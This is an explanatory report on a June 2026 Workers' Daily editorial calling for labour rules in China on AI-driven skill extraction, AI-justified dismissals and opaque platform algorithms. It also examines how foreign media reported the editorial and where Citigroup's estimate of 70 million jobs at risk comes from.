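# The Workers' Daily editorial of June 2026 on AI and workers' rights in China

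## Who publishes Workers' Daily, and why does its opinion count?

On 11 June 2026 Workers' Daily, the newspaper of China's official trade union federation, ran an editorial asking for new labour rules in response to the spread of artificial intelligence at work. In *As the AI Wave Rolls In* (2026), staff commentator Zhang Weijie named three harms: employers copying what their staff know into AI systems, employers using AI as an excuse for dismissals, and opaque software that manages people's work. Bloomberg's *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* (2026) described the piece as an "unusually blunt" call from a state-run paper. The editorial does not bind any ministry, court or company, so its influence depends on who backs the paper and how China makes labour rules.

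### The newspaper and the union federation

The All-China Federation of Trade Unions (ACFTU) launched Workers' Daily in July 1949, a few months before the founding of the People's Republic. Li Lisan, then head of the federation, had organised coal miners early in his career and wanted a paper that labourers would read. Most of them found People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, hard to read. According to Lingua Sinica's *A Loyal Megaphone on Labor*, the early editors rewrote bulletins from the state news agency Xinhua in simpler Chinese and chose workers from across the country as authors. The aim was to guide workers on Party thinking, and in Lingua Sinica's judgement the paper has amplified the Party's voice ever since.

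The ACFTU was founded on 1 May 1925, has about 300 million members and is the only legal union organisation in China. Its position rests on the Trade Union Law, which the legislature adopted in 1992 and last amended in December 2021. Article 2 places the unions under Communist Party leadership and describes them as "a bridge and bond" between the Party and the workers (*Trade Union Law of the People's Republic of China*, English text, China Daily, 2021). Article 6 makes defending workers' rights their basic duty, but they must also assist the government in its work (Article 5) and take economic development as their central task (Article 4). The ACFTU's own constitution went further, calling the unions an "important social pillar of the state power" (All-China Federation of Trade Unions, 2008).

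Under Articles 10 to 12 of the law, higher unions lead lower ones, the ACFTU is the single national body at the top, and workers who want to set up a union in their company need the approval of the union one level up. The Party controls the appointment of the federation's national and regional leaders. In 1998 a committee of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, criticised the clause in Article 4 that lets the unions' national congress write one constitution for all unions. The labour website global-labour.info argues that this clause prevents independent unions. The clause is still in the law, in almost the same words.

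Whether or not the ACFTU can stand up to employers, its newspaper's calls for new labour rules count because the federation has helped write the existing ones. NPC Observer's *Trade Unions Law of the People's Republic of China*, a legislative history of the act, lists the ACFTU as one of two principal drafters. The federation also had a large part in the Labour Contract Law of 2008, which governs most dismissals.

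### How official is an editorial?

Professional readers of Chinese state media grade a comment by the rank of whoever issued it. The rule comes from Alice L. Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, and The China Project based its 2017 guide, *Who speaks for the Chinese government?*, on it. An editorial in People's Daily ranks very high because it represents the paper and therefore its sponsor, the Party's Central Committee. Articles signed by individual scholars or Party members rank lower. Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that foreign reporters like to quote, ranks lowest. It belongs to People's Daily but is a commercial venture and does not speak for its owner.

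By the same reasoning, an editorial in Workers' Daily represents the ACFTU, which is led by the Party but cannot make rules for employers. The June editorial is also a mixed case, because the paper labelled it an editorial but Zhang signed it, and the policy analysts at Trivium China called it a commentary in *Workers’ Daily weighs in on AI and labor issues* (2026). The guide's examples all come from foreign affairs, so applying its scale to a labour newspaper takes some extrapolation.

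A second clue is that the censors evidently allowed discussion of the subject. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the Party's publicity department texts newsroom leaders, sometimes just before the paper goes to print, to tell them which subjects not to "hype". Workers' Daily ran a series of reports on AI and workers' rights before the editorial, and the financial newspaper Securities Times republished the editorial itself. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, told The China Project that even low-ranking commentary shows "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China" and can reveal domestic pressure that the government feels and has chosen to tolerate.

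The Next Web, in *China’s state-run Workers’ Daily calls for a ‘dam’ to protect labour rights*, read much more into the editorial. It described Workers' Daily as the Party's channel for signalling labour policy and took the series as a sign that Beijing was preparing a broader regulatory framework. That may be true, but the editorial is weak evidence for it. Zhang wrote that a consensus "is taking shape", which is how people argue for a decision that has not yet been made, and conceded that AI had so far affected only a limited number of workers. There was better evidence of the government's intentions in January 2026, when the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security said that it would issue a document on AI and employment. That ministry makes and enforces most labour policy, and the union paper was joining a discussion it had already opened. The editorial is best read as the view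 of the official union on a subject where the leadership permits debate, not as a commitment by the government.

### Statutes, interpretations, ministry rules and guidelines

A call for "new rules" in China can refer to several kinds of rules, which differ considerably in how they can affect an employer. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks them.

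The National People's Congress, China's legislature, and its Standing Committee make statutes, which rank below only the constitution. A bill before the Standing Committee normally goes through three meetings, and the public usually gets at least 30 days to comment on the draft. The ACFTU can help draft a bill but may not submit one. The Council of Chairpersons, a group of senior legislators, submitted the 2021 amendment to the Trade Union Law. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank just below statutes.

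The Supreme People's Court can change practice without a new statute. Under Article 119 it may issue a judicial interpretation, a set of numbered provisions in which it tells all courts how to apply existing law. It must keep the interpretation to the purpose of the statute and report it to the Standing Committee within 30 days. Lower courts may not issue judicial interpretations. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* places these interpretations on the same level as administrative regulations.

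A recent example is the Supreme People's Court's *Application of Law in the Trial of Labor Dispute Cases (II)* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025. Some employers had been getting workers to sign away the social insurance that the law requires. The court declared all such agreements invalid and held that a worker who resigns on this ground is owed compensation. Caixin's *China's Top Court Reaffirms Worker Rights in Social Insurance Disputes* (2025) observed that the interpretation "landed like" a sweeping labour reform for millions of workers and employers, though it was not one. The court published a set of "typical cases" with it, which Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Labor Dispute Interpretation II* (2025) describes as its usual practice. Typical cases are real disputes that a court or labour authority picks out to show how it wants similar ones decided. Judges and arbitrators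 take note of them, but China has no system of binding precedent, and they do not have the force of an interpretation.

Ministries make the next kind of rule. The minister signs it, and it applies nationwide within that ministry's field. Under Article 91, a ministry may only carry out what a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order already provides for. Without such a basis, it cannot reduce anyone's rights or add to anyone's obligations. The human resources ministry therefore cannot create a new duty for employers who adopt AI unless one of these higher texts provides a basis for it.

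Documents with names such as "opinions", "guidelines" and "notices" fall outside the ranking. The Legislation Law mentions them only as "other normative documents" that their issuers must keep in order. They are written for officials. A ministry or province that receives an opinion from the State Council has good reason to carry it out, because its superiors will check. But a dismissed worker cannot win a case merely by showing that the employer ignored a guideline; the worker must rely on a statute or one of the binding rules beneath it.

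### The route of a labour dispute

Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Labor-dispute Mediation and Arbitration* (2007), a worker with a claim against an employer must normally go through arbitration before going to court. Before arbitration, the two sides may talk, with the union present if the worker invites it, and may then try mediation, but neither step is required.

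The arbitrators work under a local commission on which the labour authorities, trade unions and employers have seats. The worker must apply within one year of the day he or she knew, or should have known, of the violation. For unpaid wages, the year starts only when the job ends. Arbitration is free. The tribunal must try to settle the case before it rules, and it has 45 days to make an award, or 60 if the case is complex. If it misses the deadline, either side may go to court.

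Some arbitration awards are final for the employer. These cover disputes over working hours, rest and social insurance under national standards, and money claims of up to twelve times the local monthly minimum wage. The worker can still sue within 15 days, but the employer can only ask an intermediate court to cancel the award, on narrow grounds such as forged evidence or a plain error of law. In all other disputes, either side can sue within 15 days in a court of first instance, usually a district court, which hears the case afresh. The loser may appeal once, normally to the intermediate court, and that judgment is final apart from rare retrials. A ruling on AI and dismissal may come from any of these stages, and an unchallenged arbitration award is weaker evidence of what the law is than a judgment that survived an appeal.

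Two provisions matter particularly in disputes involving software. The law covers disputes between workers and "employing units", so a courier whom a platform treats as self-employed may first have to prove that an employment relationship exists. Each side must prove its own claims, but an employer that holds the relevant evidence must hand it over or bear the consequences of refusing. On paper, that evidence includes an algorithm's rules, but Zhang complained that workers often cannot obtain them in practice.

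### The "AI Plus" policy

The government that is supposed to respond to the June editorial is also pushing companies to adopt AI fast. In August 2025 the State Council published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as AI Plus. It is an opinion, in the sense explained above, addressed to provincial governments and ministries. It calls for the use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

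The best-known target in the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) is a penetration rate of 70% by 2027, rising to 90% by 2030, for "new-generation smart terminals, AI agents and the like". Smart terminals include AI-equipped phones and computers, connected cars and household devices. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The Next Web reported the 2027 target more loosely, as 70% "AI adoption across key sectors". The target does not specify whether the 70% refers to people, companies or devices, so a family that buys a new phone could conceivably count towards it. It is not a target for the share of jobs that AI should do or the share of firms that must use it.

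Local officials have still treated the 70% figure as a minimum. The Chongqing Municipal Government promised in *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) to pass 70% in 2026, a year early, and to exceed 80% by 2027. In January 2026, eight central bodies issued more detailed opinions on AI in manufacturing, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated.

The State Council's document has one paragraph on employment. Officials are to use AI to create new jobs, favour its use where labour is short or the work is dangerous, support training, and steer resources towards fields that create many jobs so as to "mitigate employment impacts". The paragraph does not mention dismissal or the rights of the people whose work AI takes over. Elsewhere in the document, the State Council urges every industry to produce more "reusable expert knowledge". In an office, that can easily mean asking experienced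 staff to write down what they know so that an AI system can use it, which is close to the first practice Zhang complained about.

Bloomberg noted that employment is politically sensitive in China because the leadership puts social stability first. It added that the authorities had reportedly begun warning employers, especially technology companies, against cutting jobs as they adopt AI. Its economists David Qu and Chang Shu found that high-tech industry was not creating enough jobs to make up for losses in manufacturing, construction and finance. They said this had put pressure on young people in particular and led to a surge in "flexible employment" that hides how weak the labour market is.

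The ACFTU, too, promotes AI while seeking to protect workers. *AI platform assists workers 24/7* (Yuan, 2025), a promotional article for China Daily, describes the federation's own AI platform, which gives workers legal advice and helps union staff draft documents. The federation also plans more courses in AI and smart manufacturing between 2026 and 2030. When Workers' Daily opened its series on AI and workers' rights, its editors wrote that they wanted to balance technological innovation with the protection of workers, and they did not propose slowing the technology down (Sinocism's bilingual edition).

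## What did the editorial say?

The June editorial has twelve short paragraphs. In the Chinese original, *AI浪潮涌来，如何为劳动者筑牢权益“堤坝”？* (2026), Zhang began by calling for reform of the labour law system, with better labour standards and better rules on algorithms. Zhang then raised three worries, proposed a remedy for each, spent a paragraph on regulators and closed with a claim about who should benefit from AI. The last word of the title means an embankment that holds back water. Bloomberg translated it as "dam", and Sinocism's English version uses "dike".

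Zhang took the worries from a series of reports that Workers' Daily had just published, and cited no survey. Zhang argued that the rules needed updating even though few workers were affected so far. The editorial contains no statistics, including any estimate of the number of jobs at risk. The figure of 70 million that foreign media cite alongside the editorial comes from Citigroup.

### The three worries

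The first worry concerns digital avatars, AI agents that companies build from one employee's documents, messages and habits to do or imitate that person's work. Zhang wrote that some companies now routinely have their staff train them or develop "skill packs", files of instructions and examples that let an AI agent do a task as an experienced worker would, and that some even count this work in performance reviews. Training and development require a lot of data on how a person works and behaves, and a company that collects it without proper authorisation can easily infringe the employee's rights over personal information. Zhang treated ownership as a separate problem. Employers "clone" the experience, methods and tacit knowledge that people have built up on the job, and the law is unclear about who owns the result.

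Zhang's second complaint was that some employers use AI as an excuse for unlawful dismissals. They cite "technological innovation" or a project "hit by AI", and then cut someone's pay, move the person to another post or end the contract without agreement. These employers often rely on a clause of the Labour Contract Law that allows dismissal with notice after "a major change in objective circumstances". Zhang argued that introducing AI is a company's own strategic choice, so the change is neither irresistible nor unforeseeable and a dismissal on that ground is unlawful. Zhang cited court judgments for this but did not identify them. The Chinese phrase (有法院判决) means only that some courts have ruled this way, and other courts might rule differently.

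The third worry is that opaque algorithms turn into "digital overseers". Zhang discussed this only in relation to platforms, the companies whose apps assign work to couriers and drivers. Workers cannot see how the software distributes orders, platforms change piece rates at will, and the time workers spend online waiting for orders does not count as working time. All this reduces their rest and pay. When they bring a claim, they often cannot obtain the algorithm's rules, which are the main evidence.

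### The remedies

Zhang attributed some of the remedies to unnamed scholars, in two passages that begin with "some scholars suggest" (有学者建议). Some of the demands could be met by enforcing existing rules, while others need new ones. The editorial does not make this distinction, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Demand | Who makes it | Existing rule or new rule |
|---|---|---|
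| Apply the consent and "minimum necessary" principles of the Personal Information Protection Law strictly | Zhang | Existing statute |
| Require separate consent for extracting work experience, forbid employers to force it through performance reviews, and ban unauthorised use of former employees' experience | Zhang | More detailed than the two principles; probably needs a new rule or interpretation |
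| Make employers negotiate a transfer and offer retraining before AI replaces a post | Unnamed scholars | New judicial interpretation |
| Carry out the guidelines on negotiating platform labour rules and algorithms | Zhang | Existing guidelines |
| Increase the employer's burden of proof "moderately" | Zhang | New rule or interpretation |
| Treat algorithm rules as void if the union or staff representatives had no part in negotiating them | Zhang | New law |
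| Be cautious about AI that only saves labour | Unnamed scholars | New policy; no specific rule proposed |

The demands on employee data start from existing law, which requires companies to tell staff what they will use the data for, obtain consent, and collect only what that purpose requires. Zhang presented the more detailed demands as part of the same point, but it is doubtful that the present law goes that far. Two days after the editorial, Workers' Daily published *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (2026), a report by Zhou Qian on whether AI will take over people's jobs. Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, told Zhou that the laws on personal information and algorithms give workers some basic protection but contain no provisions designed for the special position of an employee.

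Consent is also a weak safeguard at work. Cheng Huibing, a judge at the Beijing No. 3 Intermediate People's Court, told Zhou that the imbalance of power and information between employers and employees casts serious doubt on whether an employee's "consent" is genuine. Cheng was speaking of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, score and penalise work, but the same objection applies to an employee whose manager asks for years of work files. Zhang's ban on using performance reviews as pressure would address part of the problem. Shen suggested going further by giving workers a collective say over what data employers collect. The editorial calls for collective negotiation over algorithms but not over data, and it doesn't answer the question of ownership that Zhang raised a few paragraphs earlier.

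The editorial's entire remedy for dismissals comes from the scholars, who want a judicial interpretation to set a higher threshold for employers who replace people with AI. Employers would first have to discuss a transfer and provide retraining, and could not pass the whole risk of new technology on to their workers. Read literally, the duty would begin before AI takes over the post, even if the company had no plan yet to dismiss anyone. There is a practical case for a judicial interpretation. Yu Yue, a Beijing lawyer, told Zhou that the provisions employers use for these dismissals were not written with AI in mind and that it is still uncertain how courts will apply them.

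The boldest demands Zhang made in the newspaper's own voice were about algorithms. Zhang asked the authorities to carry out the existing guidelines on platform rules. Zhang also wanted every algorithm rule that affects workers' rights to be treated as an internal company rule, which the company would have to discuss with staff and publish. Platforms would also have to explain these rules in plain language. In a dispute, the employer would bear a heavier burden of proof than it does now, though Zhang did not say how much heavier.

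The proposal to make unnegotiated rules void would change the most. A platform that changed its piece rates without talking to the union could no longer enforce the new rates. This would take away a power that employers now have, so the government could not do it with another guideline. The proposal might still not give the union a veto, because the Chinese term, 协商, covers consultation as well as negotiation, and Zhang did not say what would happen if the two sides talked but failed to agree.

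Zhang then called on the "relevant departments" to regulate actively, without saying which ones. The scholars also warned about AI that companies adopt purely to save labour and that brings no improvement in quality and no environmental benefit. They said decisions about such AI should not be left entirely to the market, and that government departments should have a key part in steering them. Because of the condition about quality, the warning would not cover a system that replaced half the staff of a company department but made fewer mistakes, and most companies could point to some improvement of that kind. The scholars proposed no permit, test or penalty.

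The closing paragraph again gives Zhang's own view. Zhang wrote that the purpose of AI is to raise efficiency and people's well-being, so society as a whole should share the gains, and "a small number of employers" (少数用人单位) should not use the technology to harm workers' rights. Zhang called for clear employment rules to be made in time, but did not propose a way to share the gains, such as a tax, a fund or a share of profits.

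### The reporting series behind it

The four reports share the title "Observing the Protection of Workers' Rights Amid the AI Wave". The first three each cover one of the editorial's worries, and the fourth is about how the rules should change. The third includes an interview from 1 June, and a Hangzhou news site republished the fourth on 11 June, the day of the editorial, so at least the last two are from June.

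The opening report, *My Work Experience Was Developed Into a Skill Package*, covers skill packs and digital avatars, including one that a games company made of a former employee. In a note introducing the series, the editors wrote that there was "nothing objectionable" about companies using AI to cut costs, but they were concerned about the disputes that followed. The second report, *'AI Employees' Are More Useful*, is about whether an employer may dismiss people because AI does their work. Experts advised companies to consult, reassign and train affected staff, and the scholars in the editorial want the law to require much the same steps.

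The third Workers' Daily report, *AI Was Meant to Be a Tool for Efficiency*, covered delivery riders, ride-hailing drivers and a marketing director whose boss expected everything faster once an AI assistant could write a report within an hour. Lawyers recommended that algorithm rules follow the spirit of labour law. Zhang kept the riders' and drivers' complaints but dropped the marketing director's, so the editorial's section on algorithms covers only platforms.

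Zhang borrowed most from the fourth report, *AI Work "Buddies" Have Arrived*. According to its introductory note, experts recommend better "labour standards and algorithm rules" and a labour protection system suited to the digital age. Zhang repeated that recommendation twice, almost word for word, and each time described it as an emerging consensus. The editorial offers no other evidence of a consensus, and the newspaper itself chose which experts to interview.

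In the Chinese text of the fourth report, *AI工作“搭子”来了，劳动保护规则如何更新？* (2026), Ban Xiaohui, an associate professor of law at Wuhan University, proposed bringing algorithmic management into collective negotiation and treating rules as void if the employer had not negotiated them with the union or staff representatives. Zhang adopted both proposals without naming Ban, making them the position of the union's newspaper. Ban had also said that unions could hire technical experts to examine the algorithms. Zhang left that out, although few union officials could judge a dispatch algorithm without such help.

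The editorial omitted several other ideas. Ban wanted employers to have a person check automated decisions, and wanted workers to have a right to an explanation when software led to a pay cut, demotion or dismissal. Zhang's plain-language requirement is weaker because it covers platforms' general rules, not individual decisions by any employer. Wang Tianyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made the most radical proposal in the report. Each task a worker completed with AI would leave a traceable record of the worker's actions and contribution. In addition to guaranteed minimum pay and rest, workers would receive extra benefits, including a share of the income, based on the risk of the task, the autonomy of the AI and the value of their data. Zhang called for society to share the gains, and could have proposed a mechanism like this one.

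The fourth report also supports Zhang's caveat about numbers. Wu Bowen, a deputy head of a civil division at the Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, told Workers' Daily that disputes over AI were still a small share of labour cases but their growth should not be underestimated. The same article cites a white paper from the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court that reported a 61.68% rise in labour and personnel disputes in 2025. That figure covers disputes of every kind, so it doesn't show how many involved AI. Wu also urged judges to protect employers' legitimate right to manage their staff and to encourage innovation, a point Zhang did not raise.

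### How foreign outlets presented it

The Chinese portal Sina carried the editorial at 8:00 a.m. Beijing time, and Bloomberg had published a story about it by 6:17 p.m. Bloomberg called the editorial "unusually blunt", which is fair for some of its language, such as "shield" and "digital overseers". But the story doesn't compare the editorial with earlier ones from the paper, and it omits most of Zhang's cautious statements, including that the number of affected workers was limited.

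The editorial presented the warning about labour-saving AI as a suggestion from unnamed scholars, but Bloomberg attributed it to the official union's newspaper itself, as something "the newspaper said". Bloomberg also left out the condition that the AI must bring no gain in quality or benefit to the environment, which made the warning seem to apply to labour-saving AI in general.

Bloomberg's story also differs from the editorial in smaller ways. It said employers were "distilling" office workers' skills, with the word in quotation marks, whereas Zhang wrote of "refining" digital avatars and "cloning" experience. Bloomberg also reported that platform algorithms were worsening income inequality, while Zhang wrote that they make the distribution of income opaque and cut into workers' right to fair earnings. For context, Bloomberg added the Citigroup estimate, the weak job market and court rulings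 in Beijing and Hangzhou. According to Bloomberg, the courts stated that companies are legally required to retrain or reassign workers before ending their employment. The editorial mentions this duty only as one that scholars want a judicial interpretation to impose.

The Next Web quoted the editorial through Bloomberg and moved further from the original. It listed "two core problems", the extraction of skills and the opacity of platform algorithms, and left out dismissal, the second of Zhang's three worries. The article mentions dismissal elsewhere, in reporting court news. It also says that companies train AI on their employees' expertise and then make them redundant. That may well happen, but Zhang objected to digital avatars over consent and ownership, and the editorial does not link them to dismissals. Because its opening summary includes the 70 million figure, the article reads as a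 response to mass job losses, which Zhang did not claim were under way.

Trivium China's note of 15 June stayed closer to the text. Like Zhang, it listed three grievances, and it put digital clones first. It described the piece as a call to "overhaul labor laws for the AI era". That description fits Zhang's opening sentence better than the list of remedies, where only the proposal to void algorithm rules that were not negotiated clearly calls for new legislation.

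## Where does the figure of 70 million jobs come from?

The figure of 70 million is an estimate by the American bank Citigroup. Xiangrong Yu, its chief China economist, gave the number on a podcast recorded on 9 April 2026 and released a week later (Citi, 2026). Yu estimated that around 30% of employment in China has "high exposure" to AI and that 9.6%, or about 70 million jobs, "could be subject to displacement risk". Yu did not say by when, and added that AI had displaced few people so far.

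### What Citigroup estimated

Citi's *AI Transition* (2026), an article published the day after the podcast, gives both percentages as shares of all Chinese jobs: AI could affect roughly 31% of them, and around 9.6% face displacement risk. On the podcast, Yu introduced the 9.6% with the words "out of that", as if it were a share of the exposed 30%, but 9.6% of 30% is less than 3% of employment, or about 21 million jobs rather than 70 million.

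The arithmetic supports this reading. Seventy million is 9.6% of about 729 million, and China's National Bureau of Statistics counted about 734 million people in work at the end of 2024. In a Guardian report that ChinaTechNews summarised in *China's workers losing jobs due to rapid AI rollout* (2026), Amy Hawkins cited a think tank's forecast that 320 million people, about 44% of the workforce, would be in flexible employment in 2026. That implies a similar workforce of 727 million.

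Neither Yu nor the article explained how Citi arrived at 9.6%, and neither gave a time horizon. The bank credits the percentages to its "earlier macro work", so the calculation is older than April 2026. It did not come from the survey that takes up most of the article, in which Citi asked 1,800 people in China how they use AI chatbots. Without the method, nobody outside the bank can tell which occupations it counted or how it decided which exposed jobs were at risk of displacement. The two percentages imply that Citi considers about three in ten exposed jobs to be at risk.

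Yu described the people most at risk only in broad terms, as service workers and the young. Yu was particularly worried about services because people who had lost factory jobs used to find work there. Yu also mentioned robotaxis, which could affect more than 10 million drivers if companies deployed them at scale, but did not say whether those drivers are among the 70 million.

Yu did not define displacement either. Economists normally use the word for workers who lose their jobs to machines, whether or not they later find new ones. If Yu meant it that way, Citi was estimating how many jobs AI might take over, not how many more people would be unemployed.

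Citi's evidence that AI had displaced few workers by April is fairly weak. It rests on the chatbot survey, which suggested that people were mostly using AI on their own initiative and that few employers had formally adopted it. A survey of consumers is a poor way to detect employers who have stopped hiring.

### From Citigroup to the editorial

Reuters used the figure on 10 June, the day before the editorial appeared, in a story about Chinese companies that lay people off in small groups. Newspapers abroad reprinted the story, including Deccan Chronicle, as *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026), and The Daily Herald, as *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*. Reuters credited the figure to Citi and added that the share rises to 13.6% for workers in their 20s. It also said the 70 million jobs were at "high risk" of displacement. In its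 public statements, Citi had used "high" only for the exposure of the larger group, though Reuters may have taken the word from the full report.

Bloomberg covered both the estimate and the editorial in a story on 11 June, in separate paragraphs. It wrote that AI "eventually threatens to displace 70 million workers", and the word "eventually" at least indicates that the estimate has no date. A later sentence is more confusing because it begins "In addition to the job losses blamed on AI, the newspaper identified other problems". A reader could easily conclude that Workers' Daily had reported those losses, which it had not.

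The Next Web then put both in one sentence of its opening summary, saying that the editorial warns against leaving job-cutting automation to the market, "as Citigroup estimates 70 million Chinese workers face AI-driven displacement". The word "as" makes the estimate look like the newspaper's own reason for the warning. The sentence also no longer describes displacement as a risk, saying only that the workers "face" it. Further down, the article credits the 13.6% figure to "a Reuters analysis", although Reuters had attributed it to Citi.

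In November the Russian news agency Prime summarised a new Bloomberg story in *Волны увольнений* (2026). It credited Bloomberg Economics, the company's research arm, with the estimate that about 70 million Chinese workers are at risk, compared with about 45 million in the United States. Bloomberg's economists may have made their own calculation, or Prime may have misattributed Citi's estimate. The match should not count as confirmation unless Bloomberg's method turns out to be independent.

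If the American figure is comparable, it covers a much larger share of workers than the Chinese one. 45 million is more than a quarter of the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States, while 70 million is less than a tenth of China's workers. China has many more people in farming and factories, whose work a language model cannot do. Singapore Management University's *Measuring AI’s Impact on Jobs* reports a similar pattern among cities. Higher-skilled office jobs were the most affected, and jobs in Beijing and Shanghai were less exposed than those in Singapore because the cities have different mixes of occupations.

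### Exposure, displacement and net job loss

Much of the confusion about the 70 million comes from treating three measures as one. The first, exposure, means that AI could do some of the tasks in a job. A team at ShanghaiTech University gives Java developers as an example in Yicai Global's *China's Labor Market in AI Era*. AI can write much of their code and documentation, but people still have to design the system, deal with faults while it is running and coordinate with other departments, so an employer might keep every developer even though the job is highly exposed.

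A worker can be displaced without the job disappearing. Global Neighbours' *How AI is rewiring white collar work in China* describes Xia Xue, who worked for a company that makes micro-dramas, very short series for mobile phones. When the company switched to AI-generated dramas, it dismissed its whole Beijing operations team. Xia had already moved into AI video editing but lost her job as well, because the software had made the work easy enough for cheaper, less experienced people.

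Net job loss is the number of jobs that disappear minus the number that appear, so it can be very different from the number that disappear. An older forecast by the accounting firm PwC, *The net impact of AI and related technologies on jobs in China*, estimated that AI, robots, drones and autonomous vehicles would displace about 26% of existing Chinese jobs between 2017 and 2037, but that employment would still grow by 12%, or around 90 million jobs. This implies a starting workforce of 750 million, with some 195 million jobs displaced and 285 million created. Citi's 70 million is much lower than PwC's displacement figure, but readers find it more alarming because it usually appears without an estimate of new jobs.

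PwC's optimism doesn't necessarily apply today. PwC made the forecast before large language models, and it expected the new jobs to come from higher productivity, which would raise incomes and spending. Household spending is the weak part of the Chinese economy. Citi's *China Second-Half Outlook* (2026) found that AI was boosting production, exports and high-tech investment but doing little for household demand.

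### How other estimates compare

Recent estimates of exposure are fairly close to Citi's. The International Labour Organization warned in May 2025 that AI could affect a quarter of the world's jobs, according to China Daily's *Workforce rides AI wave as new roles emerge*. The ShanghaiTech team analysed Chinese online job advertisements from late 2023 to April 2026 and found that more than a quarter of the new positions were highly exposed to replacement by AI, according to Yicai Global's *AI restructures China's labor market but job disappearance is false proposition*.

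The disagreement is about what employers will do with exposed jobs. Zhuang Jiachi, a sociologist at the Central University of Finance and Economics, wrote in *AI进入职场，真正要面对的可能不是机器* (2026) that the ILO, in its 2025 research, expected generative AI mainly to change what people do at work, not to remove jobs wholesale. In *AI越强，越要为年轻人守住职业起点* (2026), Gu Wenjian, an editor at the business news outlet Yicai, cited an interview in which Ekkehard Ernst, the ILO's chief macroeconomist, said much the same about China. The Chinese companies Ernst had studied mostly used AI alongside staff. But Gu also reported a September 2026 ILO finding that many of the tasks in junior and entry-level jobs are the easiest for AI to take over.

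ShanghaiTech's researchers were optimistic too. They argued that jobs in which people complement AI are protected, and counted about 21 million advertised positions, 18.6% of the total, that had come from regrouping tasks. But regrouping tasks doesn't necessarily add jobs. According to Prime's summary of the Bloomberg story, technology companies have been merging the jobs of programmer and designer, which replaces two positions with one.

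Kai-Fu Lee, the AI entrepreneur who used to run Google's business in China, is at the other extreme. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*, quotes Lee as calling 40% "a very conservative estimate". Lee had raised his estimate because language models and agents had advanced faster than he had predicted. The figure is an informed opinion about jobs worldwide, with no published calculation behind it. But his reason for raising it applies to every estimate here, because an estimate that assumes AI is a chatbot answering questions will be lower than one that assumes an agent can do a day's work by itself.

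| Estimate | What it measures | Result | AI it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi, April 2026 | Exposure and displacement risk in China | About 31% of jobs affected; 9.6%, or 70 million, at risk | Not stated; the accompanying survey was about chatbots |
| Bloomberg Economics, November 2026, as reported by Prime | Workers at risk of displacement | About 70 million in China, 45 million in the United States | Not stated |
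| ILO, May 2025, as reported by China Daily | Exposure worldwide | A quarter of jobs | Generative AI up to early 2025 |
| ShanghaiTech, 2026, as reported by Yicai Global | Exposure of newly advertised jobs in China | More than a quarter highly exposed | Language models since ChatGPT |
| PwC, for 2017 to 2037 | Displacement and net change in China | 26% displaced; net gain of about 90 million | Robots, drones and AI from before large language models |
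| Lee, December 2026, as reported by Wilkins | Jobs AI will replace worldwide | More than 40% | Language models and agents of 2026 |

### What has happened to jobs so far

The official unemployment rate shows no sign of job losses on the scale of Citi's figure. Chan Ho-him and Fu Ting of the Associated Press reported in August that urban unemployment was around 5% (*Workers in China worry over being replaced as they adapt*, 2026). The rate for people aged 16 to 24, not counting students, was roughly three times as high. In June it was 14.9%, according to *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026). That was the highest June rate since the statistics bureau stopped counting students, though only two earlier Junes were measured the same way. The rate is normally lowest in June. A record 12.7 million graduates were about to start looking for work, and Zhaopeng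 Xing, an economist at the bank ANZ, expected the rate to approach 20% within two months.

The unemployment rate also leaves out laid-off workers who move into flexible employment, such as a designer who starts driving for a ride-hailing company. The think tank forecasts that 320 million people will be in flexible employment in 2026, twice the 160 million in 2019.

Reporters have documented far fewer layoffs than 70 million. Chan and Fu interviewed Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace people in coding jobs. Two weeks later the company laid him off along with about 160 colleagues. Chan and Fu also wrote that Chinese technology giants had cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, "partly due to AI", but even 100,000 jobs would be one seven-hundredth of Citi's estimate.

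But nobody has a full count, partly because companies prefer not to draw attention to these cuts. Nine workers in technology, entertainment and advertising described small, unannounced layoffs to Reuters for the story in The Daily Herald. Liu, a contractor at a large internet company in Hangzhou, said the company had begun quietly dismissing contractors in March after ordering staff to use AI tools, and was hiring fewer graduates. A micro-drama producer said production groups at her former company had shrunk to about ten people each, in a department that used to employ 30 to 40. According to Prime, Bloomberg later found "quiet layoffs" of up to 30% of staff in some departments of leading technology companies.

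AI can also reduce the earnings of people who keep their jobs. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told Chan and Fu that pay in the industry had fallen by more than half compared with years ago. For the time being, Du was getting extra work helping to train an AI model to translate.

The market research firm IDC found that 47.5% of Chinese industrial enterprises reported using AI models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6% in 2024. The match with Citi's 9.6% is a coincidence. Using an AI model somewhere in a company is very different from replacing staff with it, but the increase casts some doubt on Citi's description of workplace adoption as limited.

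Hiring data show a clearer effect than unemployment does. Zhaopin, a large Chinese recruitment platform, reported the following changes in demand between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Global Neighbours:

| Type of job | Change in hiring demand |
|---|---|
| Editing | −29% |
| Customer service | −23% |
| Visual design | −21% |
| Jobs requiring skills with large language models | +73% |

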